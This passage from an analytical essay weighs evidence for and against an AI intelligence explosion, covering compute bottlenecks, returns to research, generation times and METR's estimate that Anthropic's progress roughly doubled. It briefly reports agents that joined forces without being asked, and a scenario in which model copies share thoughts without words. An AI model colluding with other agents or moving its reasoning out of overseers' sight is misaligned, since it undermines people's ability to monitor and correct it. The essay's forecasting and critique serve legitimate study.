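Experiments support this. In results that Liu and colleagues reproduce, models did better on four sets of mathematics problems when they used a fixed number of tokens for one long chain of reasoning than when they used the same number for many short attempts followed by a vote. But voting is a poor form of teamwork because no attempt builds on the others, and a team that divided the problem sensibly might have done better.

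The theory concerns the hardest cases of a problem. In practice, a fast parallel method may work for most cases, or an approximate answer may be good enough. So it doesn't follow that AI research as a whole is inherently serial, and nobody has measured what share of it has to happen in order.

Copies can avoid some of the waiting by guessing. While one copy works on the first step, others can start on the second step for every likely outcome of the first. But the number of possibilities multiplies at each step. If each step has ten plausible outcomes, 300,000 copies can cover about five and a half steps ahead, and 750,000 copies after a merger could cover just under six.

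### Whether copies would cooperate better than people

Supporters of fast takeoff can reply that experience with human teams, or with the agents of 2025, is a poor guide. New employees take months to learn a project and can pass on knowledge only by talking and writing. Copies of a model start with the same training, and the owner can duplicate one that already understands the project, so the new copy needs no briefing. In AI 2027, Agent-4's copies share a memory and exchange thoughts without putting them into words. All this should reduce duplicated work and bring λ closer to 1, though it would not shorten the steps that have to happen in order.

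The Fermat runs give this reply some support. In August, dozens of agents failed until they had a platform designed for the job. By November, a newer model could coordinate 1,000 agents through an ordinary database. The second team had an easier task, but it had to organise most of the work itself.

However, copies with the same training don't automatically share the same view of a job in progress. Each copy sees different files and results, and today it has to compress what it has learned into messages. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* reported that agents work well together when one treats another as a tool, with a clear request and a clear reply, but still struggle as long-term colleagues with separate goals and no clear hierarchy. The same month, METR found that supposedly separate agents had joined forces without being asked. Anderson's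 *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses this incident and two others. Agents can evidently cooperate without instructions, but that doesn't make them an efficient research team.

Identical training also makes copies likely to share blind spots, so a thousand of them may overlook the same mistake or try the same few ideas first. A merged project could reduce this problem by keeping several of its former rivals' models in use instead of only the best one, but it would then lose some of the advantages of identical copies.

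## Whether more thinking can replace experiments: evidence from four AI companies

AI researchers have to train models to find out whether their ideas work, no matter how many of them a project runs or how well they cooperate. In a typical experiment, they train two small models, one with a proposed change and one without, and compare how well they predict new text. They then repeat the comparison at larger sizes, because a change that helps a small model may not help a large one. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that about 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to the final training runs of released models and 90% went to experiments.

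A merged project that stopped serving customers could have 25 times as much thinking but only 2.5 times as much compute for experiments. How much this would speed up its research depends on how far thinking can replace experiments. Thinking can clearly replace some of them, since a researcher who spots a flaw in an idea on paper doesn't need to test it.

### A formula with a ceiling

Economists have a standard formula for two inputs that partly replace each other, such as workers and machines in a factory. Applied to AI research, it reads

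Y = [αC^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is the pace of algorithmic progress, C is the compute available for experiments and L is the amount of thinking, each as a multiple of its present level. The number α (alpha), between 0 and 1, is the weight on compute, and ρ (rho) sets how easily one input can replace the other. At ρ = 1 the two inputs add up, so thinking could replace experiments completely. At ρ = 0 the formula becomes C^α × L^(1−α), and extra thinking always helps, but less and less. When ρ is below 0, progress has a limit that more thinking cannot raise.

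Suppose α is 0.5, ρ is −0.2 and a project does 30 times as much thinking with the same chips. Since 30^−0.2 is about 0.51, the pace of progress is (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.51)^−5, or about 4 times the present one. As L grows without limit, L^−0.2 shrinks to zero, so the pace approaches 0.5^−5 = 32 times the present one. The table gives the pace for other values of ρ, with α still at 0.5.

| ρ | 30 times the thinking | 1,000 times | 1 million times | Unlimited |
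|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 3.2 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 4.1 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 4.7 | 18 | 109 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 5.5 | 32 | 1,000 | No ceiling |

With 30 times as much thinking, the pace is 3 to 6 times the present one in every row but the first. With a million times as much, it could be 6 or 1,000 times the present one, depending on ρ. So ρ matters little for a modest increase in thinking but a great deal for the huge increases in the fast-takeoff scenarios.

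More chips raise the ceiling in proportion. A merger that multiplied compute by 2.5 would lift the ceiling from 32 to 80 at ρ = −0.2, and from 2 to 5 at ρ = −1. If the merged project also stopped serving customers and did 25 times as much thinking, its research would go about 7 times faster at ρ = −0.2. The speedup would range from 4.5 times at ρ = −1 to 8 times at ρ = 0, before any loss from duplicated work. The chips account for a factor of 2.5 in each case, and the extra thinking per chip accounts for the rest.

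### Two answers from the same companies

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) was the first attempt to measure how well thinking replaces compute in AI research. Whitfill and Wu collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, 11 of them from DeepMind.

Their method relies on how companies respond to prices. Over those years, compute became far cheaper relative to researchers' pay. A company that can easily swap one for the other should respond by buying much more compute per researcher, while a company that needs them in fixed proportions should keep the ratio about the same. The *elasticity of substitution*, σ (sigma), measures the strength of this response and equals 1 ÷ (1 − ρ). The two inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1, and progress has a ceiling only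 if they are complements.

Whitfill and Wu got a σ of 2.58 when they counted raw compute. At that value, a tenfold fall in the price of compute relative to researchers' pay goes with a 380-fold rise in compute per researcher. Thinking and compute would then be strong substitutes, so a shortage of chips would not stop progress from accelerating.

They then counted experiments instead of compute, assuming that a useful experiment has to be close in size to the company's largest models. If those models take 100 times as much compute to train, the company needs 100 times as much research compute to run the same number of experiments. By this count, experiments became more expensive relative to researchers, yet companies spent a growing share of their money on them, as buyers do when they can't easily replace something. The estimate of σ was now −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values,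 but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra thinking achieves nothing without extra experiments.

Which of the two answers holds therefore depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. Falling prices have made small experiments plentiful, but experiments that have to grow with the models have become scarcer.

The data are too weak to decide between these answers. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute at every company in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. The estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite implies a ratio of nine to one for the same company and year, though the definitions may differ. A constant error in the assumed ratio would cancel out, but the results would be distorted if the true ratio changed over time.

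The assumption most weakens the version that counts experiments. It gives all 27 observations the same number of near-frontier experiments, a problem that Whitfill and Wu acknowledge. It also puts training compute on both sides of the equation, which is largely why the equation explains 98% of the variation.

The raw-compute result is also fragile. It fell from 2.58 to 1.49 when Whitfill and Wu used only data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 when they calculated compute prices differently. At 0.89 the inputs are weak complements, which would cap progress at roughly 300 times the present pace if α is 0.5. The headcounts also include staff who do no research, and many of the salaries come from job advertisements and similar sources.

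Whitfill and Wu later joined Cunningham's group, whose September 2026 paper calls the pair's earlier findings inconclusive. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) also describes the evidence as mixed, and says the answer depends on whether experiments need proportionally more compute as the largest training runs grow.

### Forethought against Epoch AI

Epoch AI lacked a reliable figure for AI research, so it used one from manufacturing. Economists have estimated the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in American factories at 0.7, which makes ρ about −0.4. Epoch AI argued that a bottleneck this strong would stop a software intelligence explosion before efficiency had improved tenfold. In such an explosion, AI improves algorithms at an accelerating rate while the stock of chips stays fixed.

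Tom Davidson, a senior fellow at the research organisation Forethought, replied in its paper *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). By his reconstruction, Epoch AI's figure implies a ceiling of about six times the present pace. Other economic estimates of ρ run from −1.2 to −0.15, which imply ceilings from about 2 to 100 times the present pace. He thinks all these estimates are a poor guide to AI research.

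Most estimates come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, whereas an intelligence explosion would multiply thinking by thousands or millions. With α at 0.5, doubling the amount of thinking raises the pace by 33% if ρ is −1 and by 41% if ρ is 0. An economist with slightly noisy data could hardly tell these apart, yet however much thinking is added, the pace can at most double if ρ is −1, while it can rise without limit if ρ is 0.

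Davidson also points out that bottlenecks appear weaker in estimates over longer periods. Charles Jones suggested that a factory with a sudden surplus of workers can't use them well at first, but that people later invent ways of working that make good use of them. Davidson thinks fast-thinking AIs might make this adjustment in days or weeks instead of decades. This is one of the few points in the debate where the speed of each copy matters more than the total amount of thinking. But the AIs would still have to try out new ways of doing research, and some of those trials would need chips too.

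Economic estimates also describe the effect of adding workers, not of improving them. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster AI would progress if every researcher were as good as the best one at their company instead of the median one. Their median answer was six times faster. This is a small sample of guesses, but a sixfold speedup would already reach the ceiling implied by the manufacturing figure.

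Davidson gives most weight to two other arguments. The first is that the ceilings are implausibly low, because a company with unlimited superhuman researchers could run smaller experiments, stop failing ones early, choose better ideas and optimise all of its software. He finds a maximum speed-up below 10 implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible. The second is that progress can come by several routes, such as better training data or better tools around a model. A bottleneck on one route doesn't block the others, and researchers will choose whichever needs the least compute.

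Davidson concludes that ρ most likely lies between −0.2 and 0. He estimates a 10–40% chance of a very large software explosion despite compute bottlenecks, meaning a 100,000-fold gain within a year in effective training compute (actual compute multiplied by the efficiency gains from better software). In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, he and Tom Houlden estimate about a 60% chance that such an explosion packs more than three years of AI progress into one year, and about a 20% chance that it packs in more than ten.

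The argument about multiple routes is strong because manufacturing offers few comparable alternatives. The argument about ceilings is weaker because it depends on a judgement about what unlimited researchers could do, and Davidson accepts that a sceptic could disagree.

His figures also depend on setting α to 0.5, which he treats as the less important choice. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimate that compute accounts for about two thirds of a leading laboratory's research spending. If companies spend efficiently, α should equal that share. With α at two thirds and ρ at −0.2, the ceiling falls from 32 to 7.6, and 30 times as much thinking raises the pace only 2.5-fold.

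Ho and Whitfill's argument, which Epoch AI published, implies that chips could hold back an explosion without setting a hard limit on the pace of research. At ρ = 0 and with two thirds of the weight on compute, the pace rises only with the cube root of thinking, so a thousandfold increase in thinking makes research ten times faster. This cuts all their estimates of the returns to research to a third, below the level needed for progress to keep accelerating.

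### Discoveries that pay off in large training runs

Part of the dispute is whether small experiments are enough. Davidson notes that over the past ten years, the largest training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of chips, so the world can now run fewer experiments of near-frontier size. If progress depended on those experiments, he argues, it should have slowed, but it hasn't.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) offer another explanation for the steady progress. An earlier study had found that better algorithms made language-model training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. To find out where the gain came from, Gundlach's team trained small models with and without various improvements. Together, these improvements made training only about 8 times more efficient. Multiplying their individual gains gives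 22 times, so their effects partly overlap.

Most of the missing gain appeared in comparisons between models of different sizes. These tests compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, the older design it replaced. The LSTM needed 8 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. Extended to the larger training runs of 2023, this trend accounts for most of a total gain of 3,360-fold. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain comes from two changes whose benefits grow with scale, the Transformer and a better balance between model size and training text.

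Much of the progress that seemed to come from new algorithms may therefore have come from a few old discoveries that gave larger gains as training runs grew. Progress could then have stayed fast even while near-frontier experiments became scarcer, which weakens Davidson's argument. Such progress would also slow if the supply of chips stopped growing.

However, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* objects that the extrapolation is long, covering about five orders of magnitude of compute, and that the study largely leaves out better data and the later training that teaches models to reason. Gundlach and colleagues report that changing the difference between the two designs' growth rates by 25% moves the total gain from 3,360 to between 485 and 35,860, though the Transformer and the better balance still account for most of it.

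In *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, James Tillman, a research fellow at Forethought, uses figures from an earlier version of the study to consider what this would mean for progress on a fixed stock of chips. Algorithmic efficiency doubled about every 7 months when training runs grew as they actually did. It doubled only every 13 months when every run was held at 10^18 operations, about 17 minutes' work for one H100, and nearly all of that gain came from the Transformer. The slowdown may be even larger, because Gundlach and colleagues treated mixtures of experts as a constant twofold gain, while other studies put that gain at 7 to 20 times and found it grew with scale.

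Tillman thinks the finding can support arguments for or against an explosion. Past progress on fixed compute was slower than people believed, which makes an explosion look less likely. But if each range of compute has its own useful algorithms, a project with much larger training runs than today's might find many that nobody could have noticed before. More compute also makes good ideas easier to recognise, since in a large enough run even a badly built Transformer would easily beat an LSTM.

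#### What small experiments can reveal

Tillman and Davidson discussed automated researchers with small experiment budgets in *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre*, a Forethought podcast episode from November 2026. If thinking grows 1,000-fold on the same chips, the researchers must run far fewer experiments per idea or make them much smaller. An algorithm that works best at scale can look much worse in a small experiment than it is.

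Researchers disagree about how often that has happened. A University of Chicago team reported in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* that the largest advances had needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. A critic on LessWrong replied that the three largest advances on the team's list all began at tiny scale, even if later versions relied on bigger experiments.

The two discoveries that Gundlach and colleagues emphasise give different evidence on whether large experiments are needed. The Transformer needed 8 times less compute than the LSTM even in very small models, so a small experiment would have been enough to find it, though not to show how valuable it would become. The second discovery, a better balance between model size and amount of training text, corrected an earlier rule that was wrong partly because it was based on models that were too small. But later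 researchers also traced the mistake to flaws in the method, such as leaving some parameters out of the count. More careful thinking might have caught those flaws without a larger experiment.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest another reason for caution. Companies may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because they were building ever larger models and had little reason to look for others. A project with a fixed stock of chips would have its researchers look for methods that get more from small training runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent.

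A merger would help only moderately with this problem. According to the curves that Gundlach and colleagues fitted, 2.5 times as much compute would increase the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM by roughly a third. The merged project would gain more from running 2.5 times as many experiments of the same size.

### What the companies could measure

AI companies have begun to shift compute from experiments towards thinking. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. This suggests OpenAI now finds extra AI labour very useful. But without the starting share, outsiders can't calculate how much compute it took away from experiments.

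The results of a METR test were less favourable. AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. Human contributors needed about $2,500 worth of work for each 1% improvement on this task. The agents found the first improvements cheaply but made little further progress after spending a few thousand dollars, while people continued to find more. The agents' results come from a single run on one narrow task, so they don't show what a better model would do.

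The most direct test would take place inside a company. Cunningham and colleagues propose giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experimental compute, then comparing their progress. Because this would be expensive, they suggest that companies could instead vary only the amount of AI labour, not human labour, or ask research managers how much more progress their teams would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

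The survey would help establish α. If doubling the number of researchers raised the pace by about 41%, compute would have about half the weight, and if it raised the pace by 26%, compute would have about two thirds. But the survey would reveal little about ρ, because a doubling gives nearly the same result with or without a ceiling. A test with 100 times as much AI labour on the same chips would be far more informative. If α is 0.5, the team in that test would work twice as fast at ρ = −1, 6 times as fast at ρ = −0.2 and 10 times as fast at ρ = 0. Few companies could hire 100 times as many people for an experiment, but a laboratory can run 100 times as many copies of a model for one team.

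Companies could also test directly whether small experiments are enough. Ho and Whitfill suggest developing algorithms in small training runs and then checking how well they work in large ones. A full check requires enough compute for a frontier training run, so only a few organisations could do it. The leading laboratories probably already have much of the evidence in their records of how ideas that succeeded in small runs performed in large ones. Publishing those results without describing the algorithms would show how often success in small runs fails to carry over, while keeping the most valuable secrets.

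## Whether faster research keeps speeding itself up: Anthropic in 2026

In autumn 2026 Anthropic let outsiders examine some of the internal evidence that earlier studies had lacked. The evaluation group METR assessed whether Anthropic's models were speeding up the development of their successors, the feedback that a fast takeoff depends on. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, mainly because of AI.

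METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time people at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Lorica (2026) writes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that they interviewed about 15 employees and studied employee surveys, records of training compute and staffing, and benchmark results for released and unreleased models.

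The main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), so Anthropic had made about two years of progress at its earlier pace in one year. METR applied this conclusion only to well-specified tasks and would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

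Other reasonable analyses of the same benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other companies' models, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the recent acceleration, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone could fit a single jump in early 2026 followed by a return to the old pace, but the unreleased internal models show continued faster progress.

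METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. Outsiders can't check that guess because Anthropic, which had the right to redact the report, removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to keep secrets from other developers. METR also said that much of the redacted evidence could be interpreted in more than one way.

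Anthropic's own estimates were close to METR's. In August it said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the private version of the same document the company gave a central estimate just below two and allowed that the true figure might be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. Whether the figure reaches two matters because Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling caused by AI as a warning threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with the company that its July models posed little catastrophic risk, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

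### Ten times the labour, twice the progress

Doubling overall progress requires speeding up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026) estimates how much more in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She works at METR but had no part in the study.

Better models come from better algorithms and more training compute. If compute keeps growing at its previous rate, algorithms have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before to double the overall pace of progress. Cotra widens this range to between 2 and 3 because the size and cause of the speed-up are uncertain. Finding better algorithms takes labour and experiments. If the two have equal weight, the pace of algorithmic improvement rises with the square root of labour, so researchers must work 4 to 9 times as fast. Working faster also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises the requirement to perhaps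 10 times by now. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about 12 times.

Cotra compares this to a bubble in which researchers live through ten days for every day outside. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls the same idea "serial labor acceleration", in which people do everything faster, including meetings and thinking. Having ten times as many people would achieve less, and Cotra doubts that Anthropic could have matched the gain by hiring any number of them. Even by this generous measure, working ten times faster only doubles progress.

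The result surprised many specialists. In April, Redwood Research thought even a fourfold speed-up of Anthropic's staff very unlikely. According to Mowshowitz, Redwood researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up overall progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 during the year.

Karthik Tadepalli, of the research organisation GovAI, disputes how much of the acceleration is due to AI. He argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) that a company whose researchers work faster has good reason to give them more chips for experiments. METR's conclusion about training compute doesn't settle this, because research compute can grow separately. Tadepalli's formula makes software progress proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If research compute grows in step with labour, labour accounts for 55% of the software speed-up. Multiplying that by METR's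 80% gives 44%, consistent with Tadepalli's conclusion that AI's share is below half.

Tadepalli infers the growth in research compute from Anthropic's incentives, so his argument depends on that inference. Anthropic gained a lot of hardware in this period, including all of xAI's Colossus 1, but it may have used much of it to serve customers. If he is right, the finding is weaker evidence that software alone can keep accelerating and stronger evidence that extra chips help. A merger would then be more useful than we would expect from METR's 80% figure.

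### When each doubling comes sooner than the last

One speed-up leads to another only if better AI adds to research faster than new ideas get harder to find. The usual measure of this balance is the *returns to research*, r, the number of times software efficiency doubles each time the total research effort to date doubles.

Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many researchers. If r is 2, one doubling of total effort brings two doublings of efficiency, so a single doubling of efficiency needs only 41% more total effort. The next doubling then takes 1.41 times as much work as the last, but with twice the workforce it is finished in 0.71 times the time. If r is 0.5, each doubling takes four times as much work as the one before, and twice the workforce needs twice as long. Starting from a doubling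 that takes 12 months, the series are:

- r = 2: 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2, 3 months and so on
- r = 1: 12, 12, 12, 12, 12 months and so on
- r = 0.5: 12, 24, 48, 96, 192 months and so on

In general, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the previous one. With r at 2, infinitely many doublings would fit into 41 months. Yudkowsky's 1996 series, in which every step takes half as long as the last, is the extreme case in which ideas never get harder to find. These figures assume that researchers don't duplicate one another's work. Duplication shrinks the change in doubling time from one doubling to the next, but acceleration still requires r above 1.

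A merger doesn't change r in this model, so it can bring an explosion forward but can't turn a slowing process into an accelerating one. With 2.5 times the chips, a project could complete each doubling up to 2.5 times faster. At r = 2, the whole series would shrink from 41 months to 16. At r = 0.5, the first three doublings would take 4.8, 9.6 and 19.2 months, so by the third the merged project would be slower than it was before the merger.

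#### What the estimates of r say

Researchers estimate r by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast the research workforce has grown. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses annual growth of about 2.5-fold in AI efficiency and about 2.4-fold in the research workforce. That is 1.33 doublings of efficiency for 1.24 doublings of the workforce, so r is about 1.07.

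In a 2025 paper on automated AI research, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson gave a range of 1 to 4. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates that year ran from about 1.2 to 1.9. Davidson and Houlden's central estimate was 1.2. A 2024 study by Erdil and colleagues found a lower figure for chess programs. The last column of the table shows how long the fifth doubling would take under each estimate if the first took 12 months.

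| Source | Evidence from | Central estimate of r | Range | Length of fifth doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Several fields | None given | 1–4 | 1.5 to 12 months |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 3.3 months |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | 6.8 months |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | 7.6 months |
| Tadepalli | Mainly language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 10 months |
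| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | 21 months |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but four of the six ranges extend clearly below it. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* calculates that if r stayed between 1.2 and 1.9 after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, AI progress would become ten times faster than it is today within about a year and a half.

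The inputs are poor, however. Epoch AI warns that relaxing some of the statistical assumptions could change some estimates of software progress by almost a factor of ten. The estimates in the table also treat labour as the only input to research. Ho and Whitfill's estimates fall below 1 if compute for experiments gets two thirds of the weight.

#### More researchers or better ones

The simple version of r treats quality and quantity as interchangeable. Tadepalli objects that no number of first-year computer science students could replace Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. His model therefore separates *efficiency*, how much research AI does per unit of compute on tasks it can already perform, from *capability*, the share of research tasks it can perform at all.

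Progress keeps accelerating only if the returns on both efficiency and capability are above 1. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit overall progress, while improving capability alone means the owner has to spread the same chips over more tasks.

Tadepalli measures capability with METR's *time horizon*, the length of task, in human working time, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. This horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. From the distribution of task lengths, he estimates that each doubling automates about 60% of the research work that still needs people, and he attributes a little under half of the trend to better software. These estimates give capability returns of 3.45, with a 95% interval of 0.6 to 8.22. Efficiency returns are much closer to the threshold, at 1.07, and are lower than capability returns in 80% of his simulations.

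An explosion occurs in 49% of the simulations. Tadepalli stresses that this figure depends on the ranges he chose for noisy historical data, so it is not a probability. The model also leaves out compute for experiments and training, so it tests only whether AI labour can replace human labour. Its most useful result is that efficiency is more likely than capability to be the obstacle. A merged project that gained better models from its rivals would mostly improve its capability, where the returns already look high enough.

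### How long one generation takes

The series for r treat progress as continuous, as if each small gain in efficiency immediately sped up the search for the next. In practice, developers have to turn their ideas into a working model before that model can help find more. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026), the philosopher Toby Ord calls the length of one such cycle the *generation time*.

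Ord proves that growth can become infinite by a fixed date only if generation times shrink towards zero fast enough for their total to be finite. Generations that halve in length each time, as in Yudkowsky's series, meet this condition, and even a fixed improvement per generation would then produce unlimited growth by the end date. If generations take one year, a half, a third, a quarter and so on, the total time has no limit, so growth stays finite at every date however much each generation improves on the last.

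Although nobody expects infinite intelligence, the result matters because most of the economic models predict it by a finite date whenever r is above 1, and much of the dramatic growth they predict comes just before that date. A minimum generation time rules out such an end date. Growth can still be faster than exponential, because the improvement per generation can increase. For example, three-month generations that brought gains of 2, 4 and 16 times would be an extraordinary explosion.

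Training a leading model can take three months or more, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*. If each generation took three months of research followed by three months of training, an AI that did the research 50 times faster would finish that part in under two days. The whole generation would still take just over three months, so new generations would arrive only about twice as fast. Doing the research 1,000 times faster would hardly shorten the cycle any further. The real gain would be smaller, since experiments also need time on chips.

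Very fast researchers could put far more improvements into the next model during those three months, so the limit on generation time doesn't by itself make progress slow. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a survey of research on self-improving AI, makes the point that larger gains in one generation don't necessarily shorten the next.

A merger could help directly here. Training divides well among chips, so 2.5 times as many could cut a three-month run to about five weeks if the developer kept the run the same size. If research took almost no time, the project could then produce ten generations a year instead of four. Developers have usually spent extra chips on bigger training runs, but a project trying to improve itself quickly might choose shorter ones.

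Some loops are much quicker, such as giving an existing model further training or having an AI rewrite the software that gives it tools and instructions. Ord thinks that such loops, some of which take only seconds, would soon run out of improvements because they change so little of what makes a model good at research. Replacing today's most advanced chip-making method, by contrast, would take decades. He expects automation to shorten most of these times considerably, until they reach a minimum.

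If each generation keeps improving by about the same factor, progress during an explosion would start at its human pace, accelerate as AI shortens the loop, settle at a faster but steady exponential rate, and finally level off as improvements run out. Ord adds that this could still be dangerous, since even without a runaway, a constant tenfold speed-up would bring a decade of progress every year.

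#### Fast thinking and slow learning

*Twenty Years from RSI to Takeoff*, a forum post that predates METR's report, takes the argument about generation time further. RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. The post's author expects language models to think 100 to 1,000 times faster than people but to gain deep new skills only when developers train the next model, which takes weeks or months. Faster hardware for running models doesn't help much, because training still needs the same number of calculations. Smaller models would train faster, but the author thinks they wouldn't be good enough to do the research.

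In this scenario, AI can automate its own development by 2028 to 2032, just as growth in compute slows. The systems then need years to develop useful robots. Robot factories that double in number every year raise the supply of compute about 1,000-fold in a decade, and by 2044 to 2050 each new model takes a thousandth of the time. Discoveries that need many generations don't arrive quickly until then.

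The author intends this as an upper limit, for a world in which nobody finds a better way for AI to learn, and gives a 50% chance of takeoff by 2032. Commenters replied that investors would build robots and chip plants sooner if they saw the demand coming. The assumption about learning is a larger weakness, because millions of fast researchers would have strong reason to work on the step that held them up, and current chips might be enough to use their solution. The post is more convincing on why very high thinking speed need not bring an immediate takeoff than on why the delay should last twenty years.

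### The forecasts that followed

Within days of METR's report, several forecasters moved their predicted dates earlier. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was speeding up Anthropic's overall progress 1.7-fold. Three months earlier, they had forecast less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026, even with the most aggressive version of their model.

All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. By this they roughly mean AI good enough that a company would rather keep it and lose all its human researchers than have the best human researchers in the world and no AI. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top human experts at virtually everything before 2028. They used several methods:

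| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the trend in tasks automated at Anthropic | Late 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up gained per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that Anthropic's staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Keep only the runs of their full model that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

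The dates agree fairly well, but the methods are not independent, because most rely on recent data from one company. The last method also keeps only trajectories to which the model had assigned very low probability. The model may describe the research process correctly but use the wrong starting values, or it may have some other error that affects its predictions of what happens next. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause but reached no strong conclusion.

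Cotra makes a similar but simpler argument. If the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Lorica notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the possible bottlenecks.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had expected superintelligence to take most of a decade. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he moves his forecast to 2030 at the latest, and plausibly 2027. His main argument comes from mathematics, where AI went from struggling with school competitions in 2024 to solving a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours in 2026. Critics had pointed out that these systems prove results but don't invent new fields. Patel replies that AI companies mostly want methods that work and care little about theory, so persistent search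 through known ideas is more useful to them than to mathematicians. He argues that much of the progress in AI has come from combining existing ideas.

That is a good reply to the critics, but AI research differs from mathematics in another way. A computer needs only a proof checker to verify a proof, while a new training method may need weeks on thousands of chips before anyone knows whether it works at full size. The mathematical results therefore show that AI can find difficult ideas quickly, but they are weaker evidence that developers can test ideas about AI just as quickly, and testing is the part of the research loop that faster thinking shortens least.

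Patel also reports that the tenth of OpenAI's researchers who use AI most went from about $1,000 worth of coding agents a day at the start of the summer to over $7,000 by the end of August. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* reports that AI completed 26% of Anthropic's research and development work with only high-level human supervision in August, up from 1% in March. If these trends continue, a shortage of AI labour won't hold back research for long.

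### From 1.7 to 50

The 1.7-fold speed-up covers all progress, while the multiplier of 50 in AI 2027 covers only algorithms. If algorithms and compute each account for half of progress, as in the story, a 1.7-fold speed-up overall needs an algorithmic multiplier of 2.4, and a multiplier of 50 would speed up overall progress about 25-fold. The story has a multiplier of 1.5 in early 2026 and 3 in January 2027, so on this rough conversion Anthropic is close to the story's schedule. Lifland and colleagues put Anthropic five months ahead.

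By Cotra's square-root rule, researchers would have to work 2,500 times as fast to reach a multiplier of 50, and faster still as ideas became harder to find. The scenario has 15 million human-equivalents in September 2027, which is 3,000 times the staff of a company with 5,000 people. Its figures are therefore consistent with one another if those human-equivalents are as useful as sped-up people and if a shortage of chips for experiments doesn't limit the pace first.

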